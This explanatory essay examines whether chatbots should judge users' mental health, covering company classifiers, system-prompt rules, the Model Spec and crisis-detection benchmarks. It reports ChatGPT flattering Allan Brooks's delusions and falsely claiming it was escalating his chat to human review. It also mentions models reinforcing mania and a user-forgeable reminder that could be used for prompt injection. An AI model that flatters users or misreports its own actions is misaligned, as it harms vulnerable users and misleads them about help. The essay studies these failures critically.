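# Should chatbots assess a user's mental health when they are not trained to do so?

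## What counts as a mental-health assessment, and what "not trained" means

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for tasks like drafting letters, fixing code and answering questions. Many people also tell these chatbots about their troubles, and the companies now build them to check what users write for signs of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan), psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, for example through fixed false beliefs or hallucinations) and mania (a sustained state of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, often with little sleep and grand plans). The chatbots are not clinicians, and psychiatrists, consumer groups, users and the companies disagree about whether a chatbot should make such judgements at all, partly because the word "assessment" covers several different acts.

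Take an invented case. A man writes to a chatbot at four in the morning. He has slept three hours a night for a week, he has never thought so clearly, and he now knows how to put physics on a new foundation. He wants help with an email to forty professors, to go out before they reach their desks. The chatbot could do any of these things:

- say nothing about his state and draft the email;
- draft it, and ask whether three hours is normal for him;
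- voice concern, and suggest that he sleep and show the email to a friend before sending it;
- offer the number of a crisis helpline;
- tell him "you may be manic".

An assessment, in the broad sense, is any judgement about a person's mental state, from noticing distress to naming a disorder. The question about sleep requires only noticing distress, and a neighbour might ask it. Voicing concern goes further because it also requires deciding that the signs are worth acting on and that the man should hear about them. Silence is harder to classify because he cannot tell whether the model missed the signs or noticed them and drafted the email anyway.

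Offering a helpline depends on risk detection, which means identifying messages or conversations that suggest danger, without naming a disorder. For example, Anthropic runs a small separate model, called a classifier, over active conversations on Claude.ai. When the classifier flags possible suicidal ideation, a banner with crisis resources appears. It also flags fiction centred on suicide, so a novelist can get the same banner as someone in despair. A helpline would be an odd response to the man with the physics theory, because he feels wonderful and hasn't mentioned wanting to die.

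Screening means checking many people who did not ask to be checked, to find the few who need a closer look. It can use the same tool as risk detection. A company that runs a classifier for dangerous conversations over every conversation is screening all its users, even if it doesn't use that word. In a clinic, a clinician takes the closer look, while on Claude.ai it depends on the user following the banner. Research on "screening" by language models often concerns clinical use. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental disorders who use these models, describes a strand of work that tests them as tools in clinical workflows, where a professional can check the result.

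Diagnosis is the conclusion that a person meets the criteria for a named disorder. "You may be manic" is close to a diagnosis, despite the "may". Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the written instructions that the model reads before each conversation, similarly describes attributing someone's state to a condition they have not named as "a diagnostic claim even when phrased conversationally". Yet Anthropic also instructs Claude to share its concerns openly when it notices signs of mania or psychosis, as long as it does not name the condition.

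OpenAI drew its line in nearly the same place. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, includes an example close to the invented one (OpenAI, 2025). A user who has not slept for two nights feels near to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply mentions the lost sleep and the possibly impulsive decision, and suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one. OpenAI titles the example "Prominent signs of mania", but the reply never uses the word mania. The company wants the model to act on the judgement without naming it. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version with one that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found "philosophically and practically similar".

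A chatbot has good reason not to name a condition. In The Washington Post's *What is 'AI psychosis' and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, lists drug use, trauma, sleep deprivation, fever and conditions such as schizophrenia among the things that can trigger psychosis. To diagnose it, psychiatrists look for delusions, disorganised thinking or hallucinations. The email to forty professors is consistent with several of those causes, but a healthy man with a newborn and an obsession could also have written it. A clinician can examine him, talk to his wife and see him again, while the chatbot has only what he types.

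### Four senses of "trained"

Critics say that chatbots are not trained to assess mental health, while companies say they have trained them to do so. Both can be right, because "trained" has at least four meanings.

"Trained" can mean having learned from psychiatric texts, and chatbots have plenty of this training. Their developers train the underlying models on vast collections of writing that include clinical knowledge. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) points out that this text is largely unfiltered, so the models can also pick up errors and prejudices about mental illness. Still, *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) cites earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 did well at diagnosing written psychiatric cases and GPT-4 rated suicide risk much as professionals did, and both models are now several generations old. But reading cannot give a model practice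 with patients whose answers are incomplete or untrue.

"Trained" can also mean tuned with clinicians' feedback. After the first round of learning, a company adjusts the model by rewarding the answers it prefers, and clinicians can help decide which answers those are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote model answers, rated the safety of the chatbot's replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes similar work on danger that becomes clear only over many messages. Anthropic uses feedback from ordinary people about how Claude should act, along with advice from in-house experts. It is therefore out of date to call the leading chatbots wholly untrained in this second sense. But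 this training teaches a model how to reply, and clinicians don't fully agree on which replies are desirable. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time, so on roughly a quarter of the judgements there was no settled professional answer for the model to learn.

The third meaning is "validated for the task". Researchers validate a detector by comparing its verdicts with a more reliable measure, such as a clinician's interview, to find out how often it errs on the kind of people it will be used on. General-purpose chatbots mostly lack this validation. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 scored 92 percent on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. The score measures how often replies complied with OpenAI's own description of good behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the model is right when it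 judges that a user is manic.

Outside testing has grown quickly since *Between Help and Harm* (2025) observed that little was known about how reliably these models recognise a crisis. *K-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for high-risk conversations, with scoring grounded in clinicians' judgements. It argues that a lasting test needs conversations long enough for risk to emerge and materials that developers cannot see in advance, since they could otherwise train their models to pass it. *Please Reach Out* (2026) judges chatbots by the standards of mental health first aid, which are meant for helpers rather than clinicians. That seems the fairer comparison for a chatbot that only voices concern. These tests are progress, but they grade conduct in test conversations and do not follow users to find out which of them were ill. *Please Reach Out* also mentions a clinical trial of Therabot, a chatbot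 designed for therapy, but results from such a trial do not transfer to a chatbot that another developer built for a different purpose, such as writing emails. In the US, products intended to diagnose count as medical devices, but many developers avoid the regulator's review by presenting their chatbots as general wellness tools.

Finally, "trained" can mean licensed. A licensed person has passed examinations and practised under supervision, and a board can punish them for bad work. No general-purpose chatbot has a licence, and Anthropic reminds Claude in its instructions that it is "not a licensed psychiatrist". More tuning will not change this, because licensing partly depends on who is held responsible for mistakes.

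How much each gap matters depends on what the chatbot is doing. Asking someone who can't sleep about their sleep takes broad knowledge and some tact, and the lack of a licence matters little. The lack of validation matters most when a chatbot screens millions of people, because an unmeasured error rate then affects many users who never asked to be screened. A diagnosis also needs validation, as well as someone who has examined the patient and can answer for the result.

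### The two positions

One side holds that a system without expertise should not judge a user's mental health. It has never met him and cannot verify what he types. If it is wrong, the consequences fall on a user who may only have wanted help with an email. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) supplies the main premise, that nobody designed or approved general-purpose chatbots for mental-health support and that they cannot give a full clinical assessment of a user's background or needs. The federation is criticizing chatbots that act as therapists, but its reasoning also applies to chatbots that assess users without being asked. Shaw, a professional who spoke to Fortune (2025), called using AI for diagnosis "very scary" because diagnosis takes years of experience and an intuition that a robot lacks.

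Some users object more to being monitored than to the chatbot's lack of expertise. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* criticizes the long conversation reminder, a text that Anthropic adds to a user's message in long chats to restate Claude's instructions. The article objects that the reminder makes the model scan people for symptoms, which it calls "dehumanizing surveillance". Better accuracy would not resolve this objection, because even a perfect detector would be watching someone who came to talk about something else.

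The other side holds that a system able to detect danger should not ignore it. Two psychologists made this case in Khaleej Times' *UAE* (2025). Nabeel Ashraf wanted companies to train chatbots to pick up signs of distress from a user's language in real time, and then refer the user to a hotline or a therapist: "If there's a red flag, there should be a next step." Randa Al Tahir complained that chatbots could not yet flag serious danger or escalate someone to emergency care, and argued that they should. OpenAI has since adopted detection as an aim. Its 2025 Model Spec gives the example of a user who writes that he has lost his job, cannot pay the rent and wants to know where to buy a rope. OpenAI rules out a reply that expresses sympathy and then directs him to a hardware store. That reply makes no claim about his mental state, but it is plainly worse than one that recognizes the possible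 danger.

The two sides are closer than they sound, since hardly anyone on either wants a general-purpose chatbot to diagnose users. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist who tests chatbots with delusional prompts, told Columbia Magazine that a chatbot facing one should gently pause, explain that it is not a person or a therapist, and point to a hotline or other help. To reply this way, the chatbot must first judge that the prompt sounds delusional, so an absolute ban on judging a user's mental state would rule out even this reply. The two sides disagree about how sure a chatbot must be before it raises a concern, and what it may then tell the user short of a diagnosis.

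### Why the question became pressing in 2025

By 2025, very large numbers of people were confiding in chatbots. ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users that August, so even the small share of conversations about feelings involved many people. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* cites a survey in which 48.7 percent of participants who had a mental-health diagnosis and used language models had turned to them for support or therapy. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reported that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, including emotional support, and rated the risk of chatbots in that role "unacceptable". Chatbots appeal to people because therapists are scarce, while chatbots are cheap and available at any hour. Users also told researchers that they could speak without stigma and, they believed, in private, though *Independent Clinical Evaluation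 of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) calls that privacy an illusion.

Reports then emerged of delusions that had grown during long chats. Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* recounts how Allan Brooks spent three weeks in May 2025 certain that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics. Sakata told The Washington Post in August that he had already admitted a dozen people to hospital that year for psychosis after excessive time with AI. Most of them told him about their chatbot conversations, and some showed him transcripts on their phones. Psychiatrists suspected the chatbots' tendency to agree with users, which can reinforce false beliefs, and the amount of time users spent chatting. *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis* (Hart, 2025) quotes the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan as saying, "Time seems to be the single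 biggest factor."

Newspapers and social media began calling this "AI psychosis". The term is informal and is not a diagnosis in any clinical manual. It may not describe the cases well either. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart that they mostly involve delusions, without the hallucinations and disordered thinking that are usually part of psychosis. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) uses "AI-associated delusions" instead, which assumes neither a diagnostic category nor a cause.

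Caution about whether chatbots cause psychosis is sensible. Documented cases include people with earlier psychotic or mood disorders, people who used stimulants or slept badly, and people with no psychiatric history. The psychiatrist John Torous doubts that a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone with no other risk factor, though he adds that people may not know they have one. Someone in early mania sleeps little, has grand ideas and may well talk to a chatbot through the night, so the long chat could be a symptom of the mania as much as a cause. In 2025 the evidence was mainly anecdotal, and nobody could say how often such cases occurred.

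Hart reports that in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged its model had at times fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" and promised tools to detect distress. Anthropic revised Claude's guidelines the same month so that the model would identify problematic conversations earlier.

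## How companies make chatbots watch users, and what they let them say

A chat service can pick up signs of trouble in two ways. Its developer can train or instruct the chatbot to look for danger as it reads each message. Separate software can also scan the same messages and trigger something outside the reply, such as a helpline banner. Only the chatbot can talk to the user about what it has noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI have set up their scanning software to trigger different things.

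### What happens to a message on Claude.ai

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives three successive versions of one model's system prompt, the standing instructions Claude reads before a conversation. In all three, Anthropic wants Claude to put the wellbeing of someone in distress ahead of the task, and its reason is that a fluent answer can still do harm. Suppose a woman asks Claude to explain a redundancy letter and, twenty messages later, writes that her family would be better off without her. Under these instructions, Claude should respond to her distress rather than continue with the letter.

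The suicide and self-harm classifier scans the same conversation. If it flags her message, a banner appears that lets her chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or look up services in her country. Anthropic gets these contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. The banner shows the Samaritans to a user in Britain and Life Link to a user in Japan.

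The banner does not depend on Claude's reply, so she sees it even if Claude misreads her and keeps discussing notice periods. It also makes no claim about her. A novelist who gets it by mistake loses a second or two, whereas a reply that treated him as suicidal would disrupt his work. But the classifier would not flag the man with the physics theory, so no one will mention his lost sleep unless Claude does.

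In its account of the classifier, Anthropic describes no further step for the woman, such as having an employee read the flagged conversation or calling a relative or the police. The company does review flagged chats to keep minors off Claude.ai, which is for adults. When a user gives an age under 18, a classifier flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic closes the account if it confirms that the user is a minor.

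The company can also insert its own text after the user's message, before Claude answers. In the instructions for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists six such reminders and warnings, which it may send when a classifier fires or another condition is met. None of the six has a name that refers to suicide or distress, so the suicide classifier seems to trigger only the banner shown to the user, with no message to Claude. One of the six, the long conversation reminder, is a security risk because Anthropic attaches it to the end of the user's own message, where a user could type a fake one. Anthropic therefore instructs Claude to be cautious about such text and promises that a real reminder will never loosen Claude's restrictions.

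### OpenAI's model switching and alerts

OpenAI may answer a message like the woman's with a different model. In September 2025 it announced that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. It would do this whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The switch applies to single messages, so the model can change from one reply to the next. Some users who had chosen a model for its warmth objected that the company was overruling them without notice. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

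Training the default model to respond well to distress reduces the need to switch users to another model, which suddenly changes the chatbot's voice. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable replies by 65 to 80 percent.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to hurt other people, a small team of trained staff reads the conversation. The staff can ban the account, and they may refer the case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

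A month later OpenAI introduced parental controls, with a different rule for teenagers whose parents have linked accounts. If the systems detect possible self-harm, staff review the situation and, if they see signs of acute distress, contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI said it was still working out when to call the emergency services, for example if a life was in danger and no parent answered. It was also considering letting adults name a trusted contact in advance.

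A mistaken flag does more harm at each of these stages. A user soon forgets a needless banner, and a needless change of model may only make the chat stiffer. A needless alert tells a mother that her son may be suicidal when he was writing a short story, and he may then stop confiding in the chatbot and in her. The human reviewer is there to prevent this by taking the closer look that screening is supposed to lead to. But the reviewer, like the chatbot, sees only the text, and a stranger has to read a private conversation. These drawbacks seem acceptable when a teenager is in real danger, because a parent who is alerted can go to him in person.

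### The long conversation reminder and its critics

In 2025 Anthropic used the long conversation reminder to tell Claude to watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation (a sense of being cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) or lost contact with reality, and to raise its concerns openly. The system prompts that Anthropic published that year for Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 included the same instruction. Claude was to raise its concerns "without either sugar coating them or being infantilizing", and to stay alert to a growing detachment from reality even when a chat had begun harmlessly. Claude therefore had the instruction from the start of every conversation, and the reminder repeated it in long ones.

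One objection is that conversation length triggered the added text, though length is weak evidence about a person's mental health. Someone four hours into fixing a payroll program got the same text as someone three weeks into a delusion. The wording also invited suspicion. Anthropic had told the model to watch for escalation, and if a harmless beginning is no reassurance, an excited message about a new idea can look like the next step. The UX Magazine article criticized this as scanning people for symptoms.

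Users also complained that Claude turned cold partway through a chat. The instructions for Opus 4.1 show how that could happen. Besides the rule on mania and psychosis, Anthropic told the model to skip flattery, to avoid emojis unless the user had used them, and to point out flaws in dubious theories. Each instruction is defensible, but if they all take effect at once after hours of friendly conversation, the user may well feel that Claude has turned against him. He cannot see the reminder, so he doesn't know why Claude changed. That is unpleasant for most people and could be worse for someone who already suspects that others are watching him.

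Still, Anthropic had reasons to interrupt long chats, where most of the delusions of 2025 had developed. It told Claude that Claude might forget its instructions over a long conversation, and a chatbot that has agreed with a user for hundreds of messages tends to keep agreeing. Anthropic tested this by having newer models continue real conversations that older models had handled, sometimes badly. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

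The coldness may be partly a result of making chatbots more honest. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and it changed course more often than the larger Opus 4.5 in conversations where an older model might have been flattering the user. Anthropic also found that this pushback could feel excessive to users, and reduced it in Opus 4.5. A company that wants its chatbot to be both warm and willing to contradict a user's grand theory has to trade some of one for the other.

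Mowshowitz proposed having a separate classifier look for users in trouble, instead of having Claude do so in every long chat. Only flagged conversations would then need a reminder, and the payroll programmer would probably never see a change in tone. Anthropic could also measure the classifier's errors and adjust its threshold without retraining Claude. Much of what this requires already exists, since the company sends Claude other reminders when a classifier is triggered.

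The classifier would still read every conversation, so the objection to surveillance would still apply. It would also have to recognise delusions that build up over days, which is harder than spotting a message about suicide. But it seems better than a blanket reminder, because its mistakes would affect the users it wrongly flagged rather than everyone who talks for a long time. Anthropic would also have to remove the rule about watching users from the system prompt, or Claude would keep looking for symptoms.

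### How Anthropic changed its rules

Anthropic's rules are unusually easy to trace because, as Willison (2026) points out, the company publishes the current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, though not for its coding tool Claude Code. By 2026, Anthropic still required Claude to raise concerns but had added several limits on what it may say.

| Instruction to Claude | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Fable 5 and 5.1 (June and September 2026) | Opus 5 (July 2026) | Opus 5 (October and November 2026) |
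|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share concerns about signs of mania or psychosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not treat reasonable disagreement as detachment from reality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not diagnose anyone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not name a condition the user has not disclosed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Avoid claims about anyone's mental state | No | Yes | No | No |
| Avoid safety assessment questions | No | No | No | Yes |

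The limits in the September prompt for Fable 5.1 already appear in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the 9 June instructions for the previous version, so the company added them between October 2025 and that date. In September it added a rule that Claude must not tell people that self-harm works or helps them. It also removed a June passage that told Claude not to encourage over-reliance and never to ask a user to keep talking.

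Anthropic also broadened what Claude should watch for. In 2025 it asked Claude to stay alert for "escalating detachment from reality". In 2026 it asked Claude to stay alert for any mental-health issue that might become clear only as a conversation develops, which would include depression or an eating disorder. Although the newer models are asked to watch for more, Anthropic asks those in the Fable line to say less about what they find.

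Anthropic says it has the rule on mental states because Claude cannot verify what a user types, and this reason is sound. The rule also covers people who are not in the conversation, so Claude should not tell a wife that her husband is a narcissist unless she asks for that kind of speculation. But Anthropic left the rule out of the instructions for Opus 5, which only bar Claude from diagnosing. The difference can affect users who have never heard of Opus 5, because Anthropic sends it some requests meant for its Fable models, mostly as a precaution against misuse in fields like cybersecurity. Anthropic reissued the Opus 5 instructions on 9 November 2026, the day it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and left the wellbeing rules unchanged.

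Some of the rules lead to assessments that the user never hears about. If someone shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no specific numbers or plans for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation. A woman who later asks how many calories a runner needs would get a vague answer and might not know why. The caution makes sense, since a calorie target can make the disorder worse. But unless Claude tells her its concern, she has no chance to say that it has misread her.

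Another rule requires no assessment. When someone asks about suicide for information or research, Claude should end its answer by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support if the person is struggling. Everyone who asks gets this note, which is mildly annoying for a student writing an essay but means Claude doesn't have to guess who is in danger.

These written rules can affect behaviour a good deal. In its safety report on the Fable 5 generation, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely fixed this. With the next version, it again found that the prompt's safety instructions improved behaviour on Claude.ai. However, Anthropic applies the prompt only to its own apps, not to products that other companies build on the same models through a programming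 interface. Users of those products do not benefit from such instructions unless the company writes similar ones.

### Can Claude raise a concern and make no claim?

The instructions for the Fable models conflict if read literally. Claude should avoid claims about a user's mental state, but it should also tell a user who shows signs of mania that it is concerned.

Claude could tell the man with the email to forty professors that he has mentioned sleeping three hours a night for a week, and that so little sleep makes anyone's judgement less reliable. It could add that the second step of his derivation has a gap, and that the email will be just as good tomorrow, after a friend has read it. The first remark repeats what he said, the second is about people in general, the third is about physics, and the fourth is advice. He would know that Claude is worried and why, even though none of the remarks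 makes a claim about his mental state.

Careful wording can therefore satisfy both rules. The rule on mental states spares the man a label that may be wrong, but it limits only what Claude tells him. Claude still bases its reply on a judgement about his mind, so the objection to a chatbot making such judgements remains.

If he asks Claude directly, "do you think I'm manic?", he has raised the label himself, so Claude may use the word, but it still may not diagnose him. It can truthfully answer that it cannot tell from a chat, and that a week of short nights and racing ideas is a good reason to see a doctor soon. If he asks instead whether Claude has noticed anything wrong with him, a plain yes comes close to breaking the rule on mental states, but a no would be false. Claude should be open with him in that case, because a user who catches a chatbot hiding its opinion of him has good reason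 to distrust the rest of what it writes, including the advice to sleep.

Claude is also instructed to avoid recounting or auditing the conversation when it raises a concern, which makes openness harder. At four in the morning, few people would want to read a review of what they've said. But the man's own words are the only evidence Claude has, and he can't correct a misreading if he doesn't know what it is based on. Mentioning the three hours of sleep seems compatible with the instruction, but listing his last dozen grand remarks would not be.

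Under the clause on reasonable disagreement, his rejection of Claude's objection to his derivation should not by itself count as a symptom. Without that clause, a user could show that he was well only by agreeing with the chatbot. Claude must still judge which disagreement is reasonable, and this is hard because a man who dismisses every objection for six hours may be deluded or may be a stubborn physicist.

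Here Claude does better to assess the man's theory than his mental health. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, so a current model may be able to find a gap in an amateur's equations. If it finds one, it can say so without giving an opinion on his health. This approach isn't always enough, because a manic person can have a correct idea and still ruin himself by acting on it that night.

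Under the October rule for Opus 5, if Anthropic's model suspects a crisis, it should express concern directly, offer resources and avoid safety assessment questions, which presumably means questions such as whether the person has a plan to end her life. This keeps Claude out of a clinical interview that it could not follow up, but it also leaves Claude with less information. The woman who wrote that her family would be better off without her may be thinking of suicide or of moving out, and one direct question, which mental health first aiders learn to ask, might clarify what she means.

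### OpenAI's Model Spec in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a target in training, whereas Claude reads its prompt in every conversation. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec extended the rules on self-harm to delusions and mania. Under these rules, the model should acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing false beliefs, and Anthropic later used similar wording for Claude. OpenAI also added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, under which the model should support their relationships with other people even if they treat it as a companion.

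In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, grouping the guidance under five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Two of the values, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), apply directly to the man with the email. "Human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a reason to help him draft it. "Care" means attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms, so a chatbot that helps him also has reason to take his lack of sleep into account. A reply that offers a draft and suggests waiting until noon would respect both values.

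The new version also has a subsection on how a model should use context, including memories of earlier conversations. OpenAI presents this as a way to understand what users intend and prefer, but it also matters for mental health. A single message sent at four in the morning is weak evidence of a problem. The evidence is much stronger if ChatGPT remembers that the user wrote at that hour on each of the last six nights and made a larger claim each time. But this memory also gives the critics more reason to worry, because the user may not expect ChatGPT to draw on those late-night conversations when he asks for help with an email.

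Mowshowitz's main new complaint about the revised Spec was that many added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The same could be said of the older example about the sleepless user who wants a flight to Iceland. A chatbot will more often encounter someone who slept five hours, is excited about a half-plausible idea and would be insulted by a question about his health.

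Chatbots also do not always follow their companies' written standards. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The same caution applies to Claude's prompts, since a model can fail to follow an instruction it has been given.

### The Allan Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT in May 2025 show that detecting a problem achieves little if no one acts on it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis that October. He ran ChatGPT's messages through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and publicly released earlier that year. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85 percent for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more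 than 90 percent for affirming that he was special, which in this conversation meant a genius who might save the world.

These results show that OpenAI had a tool that could have caught the pattern early. They do not prove that the company received a warning at the time, because Adler ran the classifiers afterwards and OpenAI may not have been using them on live chats. The chat continued until Brooks himself began to doubt the discovery.

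Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report what had happened. It told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for human review, and said so again when he pressed it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. A false promise of review can be worse than no promise, because a user who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

Unlike the reminder that annoyed Claude's users, Adler's classifiers examined what the chatbot wrote, so OpenAI could have acted on their results without judging Brooks's mental health. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything a person says for days is malfunctioning, whether or not that person is ill. The company could have passed Brooks's next message to a more sceptical model, or told him that ChatGPT had been agreeing with him too readily and that he should show the mathematics to someone else.

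## How well chatbots notice signs of danger

Tests of chatbots usually record only the reply. If the woman with the redundancy letter gets a crisis line number, the model has evidently noticed the danger. If she gets more about notice periods, the model may have missed her remark about her family, or noticed it and kept to the task. A company could put a better detector alongside a model that misses danger, but a model that notices danger and does nothing needs training in how to reply.

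### Simulated users in crisis

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published the most extensive outside test so far. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. The test used 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

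Recent models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were hard cases, so these rates don't apply to real users. But the old and new models were tested with the same simulated users, so the drop is good evidence of improvement.

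The remaining problems mostly arose when users asked the model to do a task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. In Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, attributed this to poor detection: "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task."

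Failure to notice danger can't be the whole explanation. Axios also reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, with a model urging the user to seek support and then supplying the suicide story anyway. A model that urges the user to seek support has noticed something. Transluce graded the models' behavior, so its figures combine failures to notice danger with failures to act on it.

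Farewell notes are also hard to judge. A woman dying of cancer may want help with letters to her children, and it would be cruel to respond with a crisis line. While Schwettmann was working on the study, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react. A stranger reading that text could not easily tell whether the friend was in danger. The chatbot could ask who the letter is for and what has happened. These questions would be little trouble for the dying woman, and another user's answers might reveal a great deal.

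Transluce found that, apart from the crisis-resource banners, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the programming interface for developers. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its system prompt had largely fixed the Fable 5 generation's problems in discussing suicide, though Transluce and Anthropic may have measured different behaviours.

### Asking a model to look for a crisis

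Researchers can measure noticing on its own by giving a model a message and asking whether the writer is in crisis. *Between Help and Harm* did this with messages from 12 public collections of mental-health conversations. Four experts and three small models sorted the same 206 messages into six types of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or marked them as no crisis.

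The researchers compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, averaged 0.645 with the experts, who averaged 0.553 with one another. Nobody knows what became of the people who wrote the messages, so these scores can't show whether the model judged the danger better than the experts did. But a model that has been told to look for signs of danger can evidently sort such messages about as consistently as specialists do.

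Both the model and the experts had the most trouble deciding whether there was a crisis at all. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. The model had more trouble with risk-taking than the experts did. When one rater labelled a message as risk-taking, the other labelled it no crisis in 52 percent of comparisons between the model and an expert, compared with 36 percent between two experts.

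The researchers then sent about 2,000 messages to five models as ordinary chat, with no instruction to look for anything. Between 0.26 and 2.79 percent of each model's replies received the lowest mark, "harmful". Harmful replies were most common for messages about self-harm, where Grok 4 Fast gave them 17.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano stayed below 1.2 percent in every category. One weakness of the design is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the messages and marked the replies, including its own. All five models are also small or old by now.

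A more lasting result concerns people who ask for information instead of describing their feelings. When asked about fatal overdoses, for example, one model listed drugs and doses. *Between Help and Harm* reports that models gave neutral, factual answers like this even though they could label the same message as a sign of crisis. Because a chatbot may not use that ability while answering a question, this result favours a separate classifier whose only task is to detect signs of crisis.

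### Noticing without acting

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help, according to new research described in the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 9 October 2026). This description fits *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study that the data company Scale AI published that month. It gives separate scores for noticing distress and acting on it.

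Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. For each conversation, a language model drafted a list of things a good reply should do, which a clinician then revised and finalised. The lists averaged about ten items. One item might be to recognise that the user may have attempted suicide, and another to give the number of the US crisis line. Three language models decided by majority whether each reply met each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

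The study covered 25 models. The table gives the share of items met, weighted by the importance that clinicians assigned to them.

| What the reply had to do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Give steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Make no harmful suggestion | 94.5% | 97.0% |
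| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Say that the chatbot is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Most models therefore notice signs of danger most of the time, though Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2 percent of the recognition items. The models are very good at avoiding harm but much weaker at doing something useful. The last row shows that the typical model almost never mentions that it isn't a clinician, which is relevant to the complaint that chatbots lack training. But clinicians gave that item little weight, and it appears throughout the test because the software that drafted the lists included it every time.

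To measure the step from noticing to acting, Rein and colleagues took only the replies that met every item on recognition. There were 36,337 of these, counting repeated runs. In 12,824 of them the reply missed at least one item on resources, which gives

12,824 ÷ 36,337 = 35.3 percent.

The best model on this measure failed in 15.9 percent of the conversations it had recognised, and the worst failed in 69.6 percent. The study cites separate research that found the same imbalance using different conversations and a different scoring method.

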